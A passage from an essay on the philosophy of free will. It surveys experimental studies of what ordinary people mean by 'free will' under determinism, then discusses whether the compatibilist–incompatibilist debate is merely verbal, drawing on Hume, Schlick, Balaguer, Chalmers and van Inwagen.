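Even if one meaning of "free will" were clearly older, that would not settle much. In Middle English, "girl" could mean a child of either sex, but people who use it only for female children today are not misusing the word or avoiding a question about boys. What matters in a discussion is how the people in it use the word. Even if Chrysippus had used "free will" in a compatibilist sense, a modern compatibilist could still be changing the subject if people who now ask whether they have free will are asking about something else.

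## What do people who are not philosophers mean by "free will"?

In 2008 Kip Werking suggested running large surveys on how people use the phrase "free will". Philosophers had already been running small ones for at least three years. Before that, both incompatibilists and compatibilists had long claimed to speak for ordinary people, but hardly anybody had asked them. The incompatibilists J. A. Cover and John O'Leary-Hawthorne wrote in 1996 that ordinary people count an action as free only if circumstances beyond the agent's control don't fully determine it. The compatibilist Daniel Dennett had written in 1984 that when people hold someone responsible, it "simply does not matter at all" whether he could have done otherwise.

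The obvious experiment is to describe a deterministic world to people and ask whether anyone in it has free will. If most say yes, Harris and Coyne are wrong to accuse compatibilists of misreporting what the phrase means. A majority saying no would support the accusation, though people could also say no because they think free will requires indeterminism, without thinking that this is part of what the words mean.

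### The supercomputer and Universe A

In *Surveying Freedom*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005) gave a story to undergraduates who had never studied free will. In the story, people in the next century have discovered all the laws of nature and built a supercomputer that can deduce everything that will ever happen from those laws and the present state of the world. Twenty years before a man called Jeremy Hall is born, the computer deduces that he will rob a bank at 6 p.m. on a certain day in 2195, and he does.

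In a trial run, some students had objected that the story was impossible because Jeremy must have free will. The researchers therefore first asked everyone whether such a computer was possible (most thought not), then told them to imagine that it existed anyway and that Jeremy knew nothing of the prediction. In response, 76 per cent said he robbed the bank of his own free will, and 83 per cent said he deserved blame. In a version where he saves a child, 88 per cent said he deserved praise. Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer, in *Do People Understand Determinism?*, give the original sample size as 21, so the 76 per cent would be sixteen students.

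The students may have thought that Jeremy's action was predictable but not determined, so the researchers wrote other stories to rule this out. *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?* (Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono, 2024) describes one in which genes and upbringing completely cause everybody's beliefs and values. The selfish Jerksons adopt Fred, the kindly Kindersons adopt his identical twin Barney, and each boy grows up to share his new family's values. Sixty per cent of participants blamed Fred for doing something wrong, and 64 per cent praised Barney for doing something right. *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2006) includes another story, in which the universe restarts repeatedly from the same conditions and Jill steals a necklace every time. This story resembles van Inwagen's replays, except that the outcome never varies. Of 86 people, 66 per cent said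 that Jill stole the necklace of her own free will.

Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe got a very different result in 2007 with a more general question. In their Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, so given what went before, John has to decide to have french fries for lunch. Universe B is the same except that earlier events don't completely cause human decisions, so Mary, who also has french fries, could have decided on something else. Ninety per cent of participants thought that Universe B was more like ours. When asked whether anybody in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, 86 per cent said no (some accounts give 84). Other participants read about Bill, an inhabitant of Universe A who burns down his house with his wife and three children inside to be with his secretary, and 72 per cent of them said he was fully morally responsible.

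The original sample for the abstract question was also tiny, at 19 people according to Murray and colleagues. But other researchers have found the same contrast many times, and not only among American students. Inarimori and colleagues report that majorities in the United States (75 per cent), India (72), Colombia (68) and Hong Kong (63) answered no to the abstract question. In *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?*, Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues (2019) gave people in 20 countries a story almost identical to Bill's, and they generally thought the man in it deserved blame and punishment.

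Nichols and Knobe suspected that anger at Bill distorts people's judgement. In a further experiment, only 23 per cent of people held a tax cheat in a deterministic universe fully responsible, while 64 per cent held a man who sexually assaults a stranger responsible. But when Florian Cova and others gave such stories to patients with a form of dementia that blunts the emotions, the patients held the wrongdoers responsible much as healthy people did. In a combined analysis of 30 studies, emotion had only a small effect.

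These experiments are weaker evidence about the phrase "free will" than people sometimes suppose. Nichols and Knobe asked only about moral responsibility. An answer about responsibility need not carry over to free will, and in later data from Murray and colleagues it often doesn't. In each of their seven deterministic stories, participants were on average more willing to say that people could be responsible than that they could act of their own free will. The averages suggest that some ordinary speakers agree with Vihvelin that a person can be called responsible but not free without contradiction.

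### Asking for a definition

In 2010, Andrew Monroe and Bertram Malle asked people to explain in their own words what free will is. Sixty-five per cent mentioned the ability to make a choice or a decision, and 33 per cent mentioned doing what one wants. In a passage that Murray and colleagues quote, Monroe and Malle write that the answers contained "no assumptions of substance dualism, indeterminism or original causes" (substance dualism is the view that the mind is a separate thing from the body). Later psychologists have built on this work. According to *Conceptualizations of Addiction and Moral Responsibility*, their model treats free will, as ordinary people understand it, as choice that internal and external circumstances do not constrain. One study in this line found that once researchers knew how much capacity for choice people saw in an agent, people's general belief in free will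 did not further help predict how they would judge the agent's immoral act.

This is the best evidence against the claim that "free will" simply means freedom from causal determination. If it did, we would expect at least some people to say so when asked. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that free will requires indeterminism, because people who explain a word seldom list everything they take for granted. An incompatibilist can say that the word "choice" already implies indeterminism. Monroe and Malle's participants did not say whether they thought so, and most had probably never considered it.

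### Thoughts that make no difference

Dylan Murray and Eddy Nahmias suspected that many study participants wrongly assume that desires, beliefs and decisions have no effect on what people do in a deterministic world. They called this mistake bypassing. Compatibilists also think that a person whose thoughts have no effect on her actions lacks free will, so a participant who makes this mistake and denies that there is free will in a deterministic world has not disagreed with them.

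In an experiment published in 2011, about 250 people each read one of four stories, including the ones about Universe A and Bill. They rated how far the people in the story could be free, responsible and blameworthy, then how far they agreed with statements such as that a person's decisions have no effect on what they end up doing. The more they agreed with such statements, the less freedom and responsibility they attributed to the people in the story, with a correlation of about −0.73. Agreement was much higher among those who read the abstract stories, which tend to produce incompatibilist answers.

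The correlation does not show which judgement comes first. David Rose and Nichols argued that people first conclude that nobody in Universe A is free, and then infer that nobody's decisions matter there. They found that a statistical model with the judgements in this order fitted their data better. Murray and Nahmias replied in 2014 by rewriting the stories to make clear that determinism does not bypass anyone's thoughts. Agreement with the bypassing statements fell, and people attributed more freedom and responsibility, which suggests that the misunderstanding causes some of the incompatibilist answers.

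It is hard to say how many, because some of the statements are ambiguous. One was that Bill "has no control over what he does". Someone who understands determinism perfectly and accepts van Inwagen's argument might well agree with that. Gunnar Björnsson and Derk Pereboom made an objection of this kind, and later experimenters tried to choose better wording.

People also confuse determinism with fatalism. In a story by Adam Feltz and Melissa Millan, God has always known that John will kill his wife, which makes it impossible for him not to. On average, participants still said that John had free will and was responsible. Feltz and Millan concluded that many people believe in free will "no matter what", so their answers about Jeremy don't show that they are compatibilists either. But the story leaves open whether John's wishes play a part in the murder. When James Andow and Cova told participants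 explicitly that an agent's mental states had no causal role, most denied that he was free or responsible. So most people do not believe in free will no matter what, and they deny it in a case that the compatibilist's definitions also exclude.

### Chance comes back in

The accounts of bypassing were meant to explain away incompatibilist answers, while Coyne had an explanation for the compatibilist ones. In *Another paper on folk intuitions about free will* (Why Evolution Is True, 2014), he commented that either the students were compatibilists or they still believed that Jeremy had libertarian free will despite the story. In the second case, they had not understood determinism.

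Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, tested almost exactly this suspicion. They use the word "intrusion" for the mistake of adding indeterministic details to a deterministic story. The 1,296 participants read a version of the supercomputer story or of the story about the universe that keeps starting again, in which the main character was either a human being or a robot. Two thirds did not think that what they had read was possible. After the supercomputer story, the researchers asked participants to rate, on a slider from 0 to 100, the chances that Jeremy would do something other than what the computer predicted. The story leaves no chance of this, but half of those who read about a particular action, and 64 per cent of those who read a more general version, chose a number above zero. People made this mistake less with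 robots, so they seem to be importing an idea about human beings and not about the universe in general.

As Inarimori and colleagues summarise the results for particular actions, 79 per cent of participants gave a compatibilist answer about free will, but only 27 per cent gave one and also put the chance at zero. Coyne's suspicion was largely justified, because most people who say that Jeremy acted freely have not fully accepted that the past fixes what he does.

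Not all of them necessarily made a mistake. The researchers had labelled the slider's zero "very unlikely", not "impossible", so somebody who moved it to 3 may only have been expressing a general distrust of computers. The researchers also counted agreement that Jeremy "has the ability to change his mind" about the robbery as a sign of intrusion. A philosopher who accepts the conditional analysis of ability, or Lewis's reply to van Inwagen, would agree with that while holding that determinism is true in the story. Counting this answer as a failure to understand determinism assumes that the compatibilist is wrong about ability.

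### Hardly anyone passes

Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis then looked for all three mistakes in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*. In their first study, 292 people read about Universe A. Half said that a person there could have free will and 42 per cent said not, although Nichols and Knobe's results would predict a large incompatibilist majority. On blame, 58 per cent gave the compatibilist answer and 30 per cent the incompatibilist one. The answers clustered towards the two ends of the scale, which suggests that people disagreed rather than being undecided. In the second study, 76 per cent said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will, the same figure as in 2005.

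Each participant also rated four statements designed to detect one of the mistakes. Among those who read about Universe A, 98 per cent agreed with at least one bypassing statement, 95 per cent with at least one fatalist statement, and 67 per cent with at least one statement that allowed for indeterminism. All of them had passed the sort of simple comprehension check that earlier researchers relied on. Across the two studies, 81 per cent of 585 people misread determinism in some way. Under a more lenient rule, based on each person's average over the four statements, the figure was still 70 per cent.

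Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer repeated the exercise with 556 people, using seven stories from earlier experiments and giving everyone statements of all three kinds. Sixteen people, fewer than 3 per cent, made none of the mistakes, and 190 made all three. Nearly half agreed that a person could have chosen differently even if everything before the choice had been the same, but also agreed with a statement that conflicts with this, such as that he would have done the same thing whatever he tried to do.

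The wording of these tests is ambiguous too. One of the bypassing statements was that it is not up to Jeremy whether he robs the bank. The Consequence Argument is supposed to prove this, so an incompatibilist who understood the story would agree with the statement and fail the test. One of the intrusion statements was that it was open to Jeremy not to rob the bank at the moment he decided to. Some compatibilists would accept that, in their sense of "open". Murray and colleagues answer that agreement with the bypassing statements was closely correlated with agreement that Jeremy's wants and beliefs had no effect on what he did. This supports their reading, though it can't show that every participant understood the statements in that way. Ambiguity doesn't explain the most common mistake, however. Eighty-two per cent agreed with the fatalist statements, for example that Jeremy would have robbed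 the bank no matter what he tried to do, and no side in the philosophical debate thinks that this follows from determinism.

In the data from Murray and colleagues, participants rated free will on a seven-point scale, where 7 means strong agreement that people in the story can act freely. Those who made the bypassing mistake but not the intrusion mistake gave an average of 2.69. Those who made the intrusion mistake, letting indeterminism in, gave about 5.3, whether or not they also made the bypassing mistake. Those who made neither mistake gave 4.16, almost exactly the midpoint, and 5.39 for moral responsibility. This last group's answers are the experiment's best evidence of what people say once they understand determinism, and they favour neither side on free will. But the group was small, and most of its members still confused determinism with fatalism.

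In 2024 another team of researchers tried to improve people's understanding with videos showing how one state of a deterministic world leads to the next. The videos significantly reduced all three mistakes. The average rating for free will was 4.33 among people who read the supercomputer story, 3.16 among people who read about Universe A, and in between among people who watched a video. The supercomputer story makes it easy to imagine that Jeremy might surprise the computer, which raises the ratings, while Universe A makes it easy to imagine that thoughts don't matter, which lowers them. The early disagreement between the two research teams seems to have come partly from their choice of stories.

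Harris and Coyne therefore cannot cite these experiments to show that compatibilists have misreported what most people mean by "free will", and compatibilists cannot cite the 76 per cent as proof that they have reported it correctly.

### Protecting blame

People may also have a reason not to take determinism seriously. Clark, Winegard and Baumeister (2019), in *Forget the Folk*, think most people want to keep holding one another responsible and adjust their answers to make this possible. In their first study, 106 undergraduates read a passage saying that human beings have free will and sometimes deserve praise or blame. Some then read an argument that all behaviour is the inevitable result of earlier events, and the rest read an argument that it isn't. The students then said whether all human behaviour could still be the inevitable consequence of earlier causes if people have free will and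 can be responsible. Of those who had read the argument for determinism, 44.4 per cent said it could, compared with 21.2 per cent of the others.

Whether two ideas are compatible should not depend on which of them a person has recently heard defended. Clark and colleagues infer that the first group saw determinism as a threat and responded by deciding that it was harmless. They admit that the argument may simply have persuaded some students. Comprehension was also poor, since only 40.7 per cent of the first group correctly answered that, according to the argument, the same past would always lead to the same decision.

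Their fourth study tests the motive more directly. After reading an argument that moral responsibility could survive without free will, participants were less inclined to say that free will is compatible with determinism, apparently because they no longer needed compatibilism to justify blame. Another study found that people also call immaterial souls compatible with scientific determinism, especially if they believe in souls. Clark and colleagues compare asking ordinary people about free will to asking them about soul mates, which many people have firm but unexamined beliefs about.

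Not all of their predictions came true. They expected that thinking about a murderer or a generous donor, rather than people in general, would make participants more willing to accept compatibilist free will as enough for responsibility, but would make little difference for libertarian free will. Among 370 students, the effect was about the same in both cases. People seem readier to hold a particular person responsible, whatever they have just read about causes. Murray and colleagues add that a wish to blame can't explain mistakes about abstract stories, which contain nobody to blame.

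Even if Clark and colleagues are right about the motive, it isn't clear which side this supports. An incompatibilist can say that people's compatibilist answers are wishful thinking. A compatibilist can reply that when people have to choose, they give up the open future and keep praise and blame, which suggests that the open future wasn't what they cared about most.

### Influence and determination

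The experiment that Vonasch and colleagues ran against Sapolsky's definition avoids many of these difficulties, but only because it doesn't ask about determinism. They recruited 200 Americans through a website, dropped three who failed an attention check, and asked the remaining 197 how far they agreed with a statement about each of five situations:

- Films: people can decide of their own free will which films to watch, even if they don't have complete control over their taste in films. 92.4 per cent agreed.
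- Advertising: people who saw an advertisement for holidays in Hawaii were 3 per cent more likely to have booked one a year later. 87.3 per cent agreed that those who booked have free will.
- Genes: people with a certain gene are 5 per cent more likely to graduate from college. 79.2 per cent agreed that they have free will.
- Neurons: people need certain neurons, which they don't directly control, in order to see colours. 73.1 per cent agreed that people with these neurons have free will.
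- The compliance drug: secret military scientists give an honest man a drug that irresistibly causes him to decide whatever they suggest, and they suggest that he keep a 20-dollar note that somebody has dropped. 76.6 per cent denied that he had free will when he decided to keep it, and 17.8 per cent thought he had it.

The first four cases describe partial influence, not determinism. A gene that makes graduation 5 per cent more likely has little effect on whether someone graduates, and a libertarian such as Kane or Balaguer would agree with the majority in all four cases. The results are strong evidence against Sapolsky's view, but they do not favour compatibilism over libertarianism. The statement about neurons is also a strange one to ask people to rate, because it amounts to saying that people who can see colours have free will.

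The drug does determine a decision, but scientists are using it to try to control the man. Compatibilists and incompatibilists both expect people to deny that he is free, for different reasons. The fifth case does show, however, that the participants didn't attribute free will to people indiscriminately.

Vonasch and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which the great majority of non-specialists did not think that free will requires an immaterial soul. This is evidence against Coyne's claim that most people think of free will as a ghost in the machine. The experiments on intrusion tested the other half of his claim, that people think the ghost could have chosen differently in exactly the same circumstances, and gave it more support.

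### Two ideas, or none

Perhaps people differ in their answers because "free" has more than one ordinary meaning. *Freedom From What?* (Simmons, Rehren and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between freedom from constraint and freedom from determination. Participants read about determined actions and about a person who, like Frankfurt's Jones, could not have avoided his action because somebody stood ready to intervene. The researchers predicted that people who call the agent free are thinking that nothing constrained him, while people who deny that he is free are thinking that his action was determined or inevitable. The first of their two main studies supported the prediction about people who deny freedom. Those same people seemed to think about constraint when they later considered versions of the stories without determination or inevitability.

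Their second study counts against the bypassing explanation. Participants who thought that determinism excludes freedom generally did not deny that desires and decisions cause actions. So at least some incompatibilist answers appear to come from people who understand that thoughts affect actions in a deterministic world but think this isn't enough for freedom. If Simmons and colleagues are right, two people who disagree about whether Jeremy robbed the bank freely may each be using "freely" in an ordinary sense, without redefining it, and part of their dispute may be verbal.

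Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, argues against treating the strange answers as mistakes. People say that in a deterministic universe a person's actions would not depend on her beliefs and values, but that a computer's output would still depend on its data and code. They also think somebody in that universe could give in to a craving for ice cream but couldn't resist one. Knobe argues that if people had misunderstood determinism, they should make the same mistake about computers. He concludes that they hold an extreme form of incompatibilism, on which determinism would destroy ordinary human agency as well as responsibility. If so, researchers who keep rewriting the stories until these answers go away are hiding what people think.

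Samuel Murray replied underneath that many of the same participants also accept that there was a slight chance the person would have chosen otherwise even if everything before the choice had been the same. He can't see how to reconcile these answers, and thinks that unless participants have taken a philosophy class, they have no concept of determinism to be right or wrong about. Knobe answered that philosophers also feel pulled both ways about free will, and that ordinary people differ only in not being troubled by it. Murray granted that inconsistent answers alone don't prove that people lack a concept. He suggested that most people have a concept of love but not of nuclear fission, and that it is hard to tell whether they have a concept of something like socialism.

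Knobe thinks the ordinary idea of free will is conflicted, and that compatibilists and incompatibilists each describe half of it. Murray thinks ordinary usage doesn't address the question that divides them. He and his co-authors think worries about determinism have always been rather academic, which contradicts Werking's belief that people have wanted protection from a fixed life since the Greeks. The videos may count slightly against Murray, because they suggest that people can learn what determinism is fairly quickly. But a concept someone learned from a video ten minutes ago can hardly have been part of what she meant by "free will" before.

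Andrew Latham's book *Indirect Freedom* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two halves. According to the summary on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Latham holds that the ordinary concept of free will is conditional, so that indeterminism, or a libertarian power of choice, is necessary for free will if it actually exists, but not otherwise. If human beings do have such a power, then that power is what people have been calling free will, and the inhabitants of a deterministic universe lack it. If physicists instead prove that our own world is deterministic, then people have been using the phrase for something that a deterministic world contains, and Maya keeps her free will.

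This would explain why people might deny free will to the inhabitants of Universe A and still refuse to give it up themselves. They think their own world is indeterministic, so they judge a deterministic one by a libertarian standard. A 2008 experiment by Adina Roskies and Nichols fits this explanation well. They described scientists who had become convinced that earlier events completely cause every decision. Participants were much more inclined to call free will and responsibility impossible when the scientists lived in another universe than when they lived in ours.

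The evidence has weakened since then. When Murray and colleagues used the same two descriptions with a somewhat different question, the ratings for free will were nearly the same, at 3.77 for the other universe and 3.99 for ours. In the larger study of Universe A, half of the participants accepted that people there could have free will, although Latham takes it as a fact that people do not accept free actions in a deterministic universe. Only about half of the participants in that study thought that our world was more like the indeterministic one, compared with 90 per cent in 2007.

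If Latham is right all the same, and the ordinary concept of free will is conditional, then the phrase "free will" applies to something that can exist in a deterministic world if nobody has a libertarian power of choice. Harris and Coyne, who make the accusation of misreporting, are sure that nobody has that power, so they would have to agree that compatibilists are not redefining the phrase.

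## Is the dispute only about words?

If "free will" has two ordinary senses, as Simmons and colleagues suspect, then a compatibilist and an incompatibilist who argue about Maya may both be right. Some philosophers think the whole controversy is like this. If so, the charge of redefinition loses most of its force, because there is no further question that anyone could avoid by redefining the term.

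### Merely upon words

David Hume argued in 1748, in the chapter that contains his definition of liberty, that the controversy over liberty and necessity had "hitherto turned merely upon words". He thought that when people have argued about a matter of common experience for two thousand years without settling it, they are probably attaching different ideas to the same words. He also argued that everybody believes in both liberty and necessity, in any reasonable sense of the terms.

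Hume used "liberty" to mean the power to act as one's will determines. He argued that everybody also believes in necessity, since people rely on one another's motives just as they rely on physical objects. In his example, a prisoner with no money or influential friends sees that he can't escape, and the gaoler's stubbornness convinces him of this as much as the walls do.

This argument depends on Hume's account of causation, which reduces necessity to the regular succession of similar events and our habit of inferring one from another. An opponent may agree that gaolers are predictable and still ask whether the past and the laws of nature left this gaoler only one thing to do.

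Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists hostile to metaphysics, called free will a pseudo-problem in 1930. According to *Free Will: A Pseudo-Problem?*, an article in Argumenta, he blamed confusion about the words "freedom", "determinism" and "will", and thought the problem would disappear once philosophers clarified them. His main example was the word "law". The laws of a state set out what people must do, with penalties for disobeying, whereas the laws of nature only describe what happens. Kepler's laws describe the planets' orbits without forcing the planets to follow them, and a law of psychology would not force Maya to accept a job.

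In *Van Inwagen on Free Will*, the introduction to his collected essays on the subject, van Inwagen quotes Donald Davidson, who credited Hume, Schlick and others with removing the confusions that make determinism seem opposed to freedom. But the Consequence Argument does not depend on Schlick's confusion. Its premise is that nobody has a choice about what the laws are, and this doesn't treat them as commands. (Some compatibilists reply that if laws only describe what happens, our actions help to make them true. That is a claim about the nature of laws, which an opponent can dispute without misunderstanding the word.)

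Schlick also needed a theory of responsibility. He held that asking who is responsible for a crime means asking whom to punish to prevent further crimes. Kant thought that a thief deserves punishment whatever effect it has. Clarifying the word "law" does not settle that disagreement.

### A name for each kind of freedom

In *The Metaphysical Irrelevance of the Compatibilism Debate*, Balaguer defends a more careful version of the verbal thesis. He opens the paper with Kant's and James's insults but says he does not share their dismissiveness. He thinks the compatibilism debate is interesting and may be important, but that it tells us almost nothing about how people make decisions.

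Balaguer argues that philosophers have by now defined most kinds of freedom so precisely that anyone can see whether determinism excludes them. Hume's kind, roughly the ability to act and choose in accordance with one's desires, is obviously compatible with determinism. So is Frankfurt's, since the past could determine a person's attitudes to her own desires as easily as it determines the desires. L-freedom is obviously incompatible with determinism, because its definition includes indeterminism. He thinks the only controversial question left is which of these kinds is free will. In *A dialogue on Free Will*, he says that this is a question about what ordinary people mean by the phrase.

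To show how little depends on what people call "free will", Balaguer invents two linguists, Carstairs and Caruthers, who study the word "planet". Astronomers have found a body beyond Pluto called Wilma. It counts as a planet on Carstairs's theory of the word but not on Caruthers's, so the two disagree about whether the solar system has a tenth planet (Balaguer is counting Pluto). Their disagreement is about the word, so astronomers who already know Wilma's size, composition and orbit would learn nothing more about the solar system from the linguists. In the same way, someone who knew exactly which kinds of freedom Maya had when she decided would learn nothing more about her decision by finding out which of those kinds people call "free will".

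Balaguer therefore recommends giving each kind of freedom its own name and asking which ones people have. People clearly have Hume's kind and Frankfurt's. There might be some doubt about responsiveness to reasons, since psychologists have found that people's surroundings influence them more than they realise and that they sometimes invent their reasons afterwards. The main open question is whether people are L-free. They could be L-free even if compatibilism is true, because the ordinary phrase "free will" might refer to Hume's kind of freedom while people also had L-freedom.

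He thinks the result would be the same if something other than usage determined what free will is. Suppose free will is by definition whatever kind of freedom is coherent, or whatever kind people have. We would then have to find out which kinds are coherent, or which kinds people have, before we could say what free will is, and the definition would add nothing to what we had found out.

The weak point in this argument is the ability to do otherwise, which is not obviously compatible or incompatible with determinism. Balaguer answers that the definition is unfinished because it doesn't say what the ability consists in, and that finishing it is more work on the meanings of words. He makes a similar point about the Consequence Argument, whose success in his view depends on what "has a choice about" means.

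But people can disagree even when they mean the same thing by their words. For example, people who agree on what "prime number" means can disagree about whether there is a largest one until somebody proves that there isn't. Van Inwagen thinks that he and Lewis likewise share an idea of ability but disagree about what follows from it. Balaguer can reply that mathematicians reason from an agreed definition of "prime", whereas there is no agreed definition of "able". To decide between them, we need some way to tell a verbal dispute from a real one.

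### Barring the word

William James described a camping party that argued about whether a man goes round a squirrel. The squirrel clings to a tree trunk, and as the man walks round the tree, it keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. James told the party that the answer depended on what they meant by "going round". The man does go round the squirrel if that means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing behind it.

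Chalmers's main example in *Verbal Disputes* is the campers' dispute about whether the man went round the squirrel. He counts a dispute as verbal, roughly, when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some word in it. So the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between two people and a real one between two others. If one of the campers thought that the man had stopped halfway, their dispute would not be verbal.

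Chalmers notes that two people can have a verbal dispute even if they mean the same thing. Suppose both campers intend to use "go round" as English speakers generally do, and English speakers generally mean passing to the north, east, south and west. Then one camper is right and the other is mistaken, but only about English. They still agree about everything the man and the squirrel did.

It is often hard to say what people mean, so Chalmers proposes a test that doesn't require knowing this. The disputants stop using the suspect word and its near synonyms, and look for something else they disagree about. The new disagreement must be part of the old one, so that if they came to agree about it, either way, they would, if reasonable, also agree about the original question. If they find such a disagreement and it is not itself about words, their dispute was at least partly real. If they can't,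 it was probably verbal. They can repeat the test on any suspect word in the new disagreement.

People who disagree about what something is can test whether their dispute is only about words by giving each definition its own name. If one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices, they can call these "freedom₁" and "freedom₂". They may still disagree about which one moral responsibility requires, or which one people really value. If they agree about all this, they were arguing only about which one should be called "freedom".

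People sometimes object that a question remains even then, because the two parties still disagree about whether freedom really is freedom₁. Chalmers answers that they can ask which of the two best fits how people use the word, and that linguists, psychologists and experimental philosophers can investigate this. But he can't see what else could depend on the answer once both parties know all the other facts about freedom₁ and freedom₂, including how valuable each is.

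### Maya without "free will"

Suppose that Maya had promised her father she would stay, and that Clara, a compatibilist, and Ian, an incompatibilist, are discussing whether she took the job of her own free will. They assume for the sake of argument that determinism is true. Clara says that she did and Ian says that she didn't. They then agree to do without "free will", "free", "freely" and similar words, and discover that they agree about a good deal:

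- Maya weighed the job against her father and her friends, nobody threatened her, and her thinking led to the letter.
- She would have declined if she had chosen to, and she would have chosen to if her father had fallen ill that afternoon.
- The distant past and the laws of nature entail that she accepted, so if she had declined, either the past or the laws would have been at least slightly different.
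- She did not create the character that she had when she began to think about the offer.

They can also introduce numbered words. Let "free₁" describe a choice that a person makes by weighing reasons and responding to them, without coercion. Let "free₂" describe a choice that meets these conditions and that the past and the laws also left open. Clara and Ian agree that Maya's choice was free₁ but not free₂. Nothing in these facts explains why they disagreed, so they need to see whether they still disagree about any of the following:

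- Was Maya able to decline, in the sense that matters when her father says that she should have?
- Does she deserve his reproaches for breaking her promise?
- Is a free₁ choice all that anybody has reason to want, or would people lose something important if none of their choices were free₂?

They may disagree only about words. Ian might say that her father is right to complain, because it will make her more careful about promises, but that she doesn't deserve to suffer for what she did. He might add that she was able to decline in one sense and not in another, and that free₂ choices would be good to have but people can live well without them. If Clara agrees with all of this, their argument was about what the phrase "free will" should mean. Chalmers suggests that J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom may be a real example. Smart was a compatibilist who justified praise and blame by their effects.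 Pereboom denies that anyone has free will, but he rejects only the kind of blame that people are supposed to deserve regardless of its effects.

Or Clara might think Maya deserves her father's anger even if it does no good, while Ian thinks it is unfair to be angry with someone whose decision the past had already settled. This disagreement is real, or at least doesn't depend on the phrase "free will". Chalmers's example is P. F. Strawson and his son Galen. P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that resentment and gratitude are part of any human life with other people, and that no theory about determinism could show them to be mistaken. Galen argues that nobody can be responsible in the deepest sense.

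The question about what is worth wanting is harder to classify. If Ian would merely like to have an open future, as he might like to be able to fly, Clara can say that she doesn't care about it without contradicting him. But if he means that everybody has reason to be dismayed by determinism, Clara does contradict him if she answers, like Dennett, that this dismay comes from imagining the past as a puppeteer. Werking and Yudkowsky had much the same argument about the alien who creates a man with a desire for an apple, and they could have had it without mentioning free will.

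Which of these disagreements lies behind the dispute about free will also depends on who is disputing. If Clara became convinced that Maya deserved no reproach, she might stop saying that Maya chose freely, but a compatibilist like Vihvelin, who thinks free will and responsibility are separate, would not. For Vihvelin, whether Maya chose freely depends on whether Maya was able to decline. Chalmers suggests that Fischer and van Inwagen also disagree mainly about this kind of ability.

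### One ability

Van Inwagen has argued for years against using the phrases "libertarian free will" and "compatibilist free will". In a passage from 2008, reproduced in *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism*, he writes that these phrases, together with "incompatibilist free will" and plain "free will", are "four names for one and the same thing", the ability to do otherwise. Libertarians and compatibilists all believe that people have this ability. They disagree about whether anyone could have it if determinism were true.

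Two engineers who disagree about whether a bridge could survive a flood are disagreeing about one bridge. Nobody would say that one of them believes in a flood-proof bridge and the other in an ordinary bridge. The phrase "compatibilist free will", however, suggests a second, lesser kind of free will that is compatible with determinism by definition. Compatibilists then seem to have conceded that determinism rules out the original kind. Lewis did not concede this. He argued that a person in a deterministic world can be able to do otherwise.

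The website that reproduces the passage calls van Inwagen's view "word jugglery" on the grounds that libertarians and compatibilists have different models of how free will might operate. They do have different models, but that doesn't count against him, because two astronomers can have different models of how the Sun produces its heat and still be talking about the same Sun.

Van Inwagen says, as we saw, that he can do without the word "free". Jansen and Näger (2018), in *Peter van Inwagen*, print a lecture from 2015 in which he does so, starting from two claims:

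- On at least some occasions when a person is trying to decide between incompatible courses of action, she is able to perform each of them.
- If anything bad that comes of a person's decision is ever that person's fault, the first claim is true.

Van Inwagen thinks there are seemingly unanswerable arguments that the first claim is false, whether or not determinism is true. These are the Consequence Argument and the arguments that an undetermined choice is only a matter of chance. He thinks there are also seemingly unanswerable arguments for the second claim. Together they imply that nothing has ever been anybody's fault, which he thinks is plainly untrue. So either at least one of these arguments contains a mistake, or the belief that some things are people's fault is an illusion. He calls finding out which the Culpability Problem, though he is just as willing to call it "Arthur", and he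 has given up on solving it.

Chalmers's test is, more or less, whether people still disagree once they stop using the disputed word. Van Inwagen thinks a very deep problem passes it. He is suspicious of any philosophical thesis that its author can't state without a favourite word, a fault he calls verbal essentialism.

Someone might object that the word "able" will cause the same trouble as "free". Van Inwagen grants that it has several senses and tries to identify the one he wants by looking at promises. Alice, who will lose her job if she is late tomorrow, asks Tim for a lift. Tim is in a position to promise it only if he believes that he is able to drive her. A pianist stranded on an island without a piano is able to play in one sense, but he is in no position to promise a recital that evening. The sense that van Inwagen has in mind is the one that matters for promising. (Kittle, as we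 saw, thinks he has not managed to specify the right sense.)

This description doesn't mention determinism, so Clara and Ian can both accept it. They can also agree that people in a deterministic world would go on making promises, because a promise requires only that Tim believe he is able to drive Alice. But Ian will say that such beliefs are often false in that world, while Clara will say that many are true.

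Clara and Ian could mean the same thing by "able" and still be arguing only about a word. The campers both used "go round" in its standard English sense, and their dispute was still verbal. Clara and Ian already agree that Maya would have declined if she had chosen to, and that the past and the laws of nature ruled out her declining. If nothing else depended on which of these facts settles whether she was "able" to decline, Balaguer would be right, and the only thing left to discover would be how people use the word.

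But something may depend on it. Van Inwagen argues that "You ought to do X" is the right answer to someone deciding between two actions only if she is able to do X. If he is right, and Maya was not able to decline, then nobody could have truly told her that evening that she ought to keep her promise. Clara thinks she ought to have kept it. Neither of them would accept that this is a disagreement about English, since it concerns what Maya should have done. Clara can avoid van Inwagen's conclusion by maintaining that Maya was able to decline or by rejecting his principle about "ought". If she rejects the principle, she no longer needs to argue about ability, but she has to explain how it could be true that Maya ought to have done something she wasn't able to do.

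### Speakers who choose their own sense

Van Inwagen claimed that everybody means the same ability by "free will", though the claim never covered all possible speakers. He now says that it is out of date, because philosophers since the mid-1980s have given the term several other meanings.

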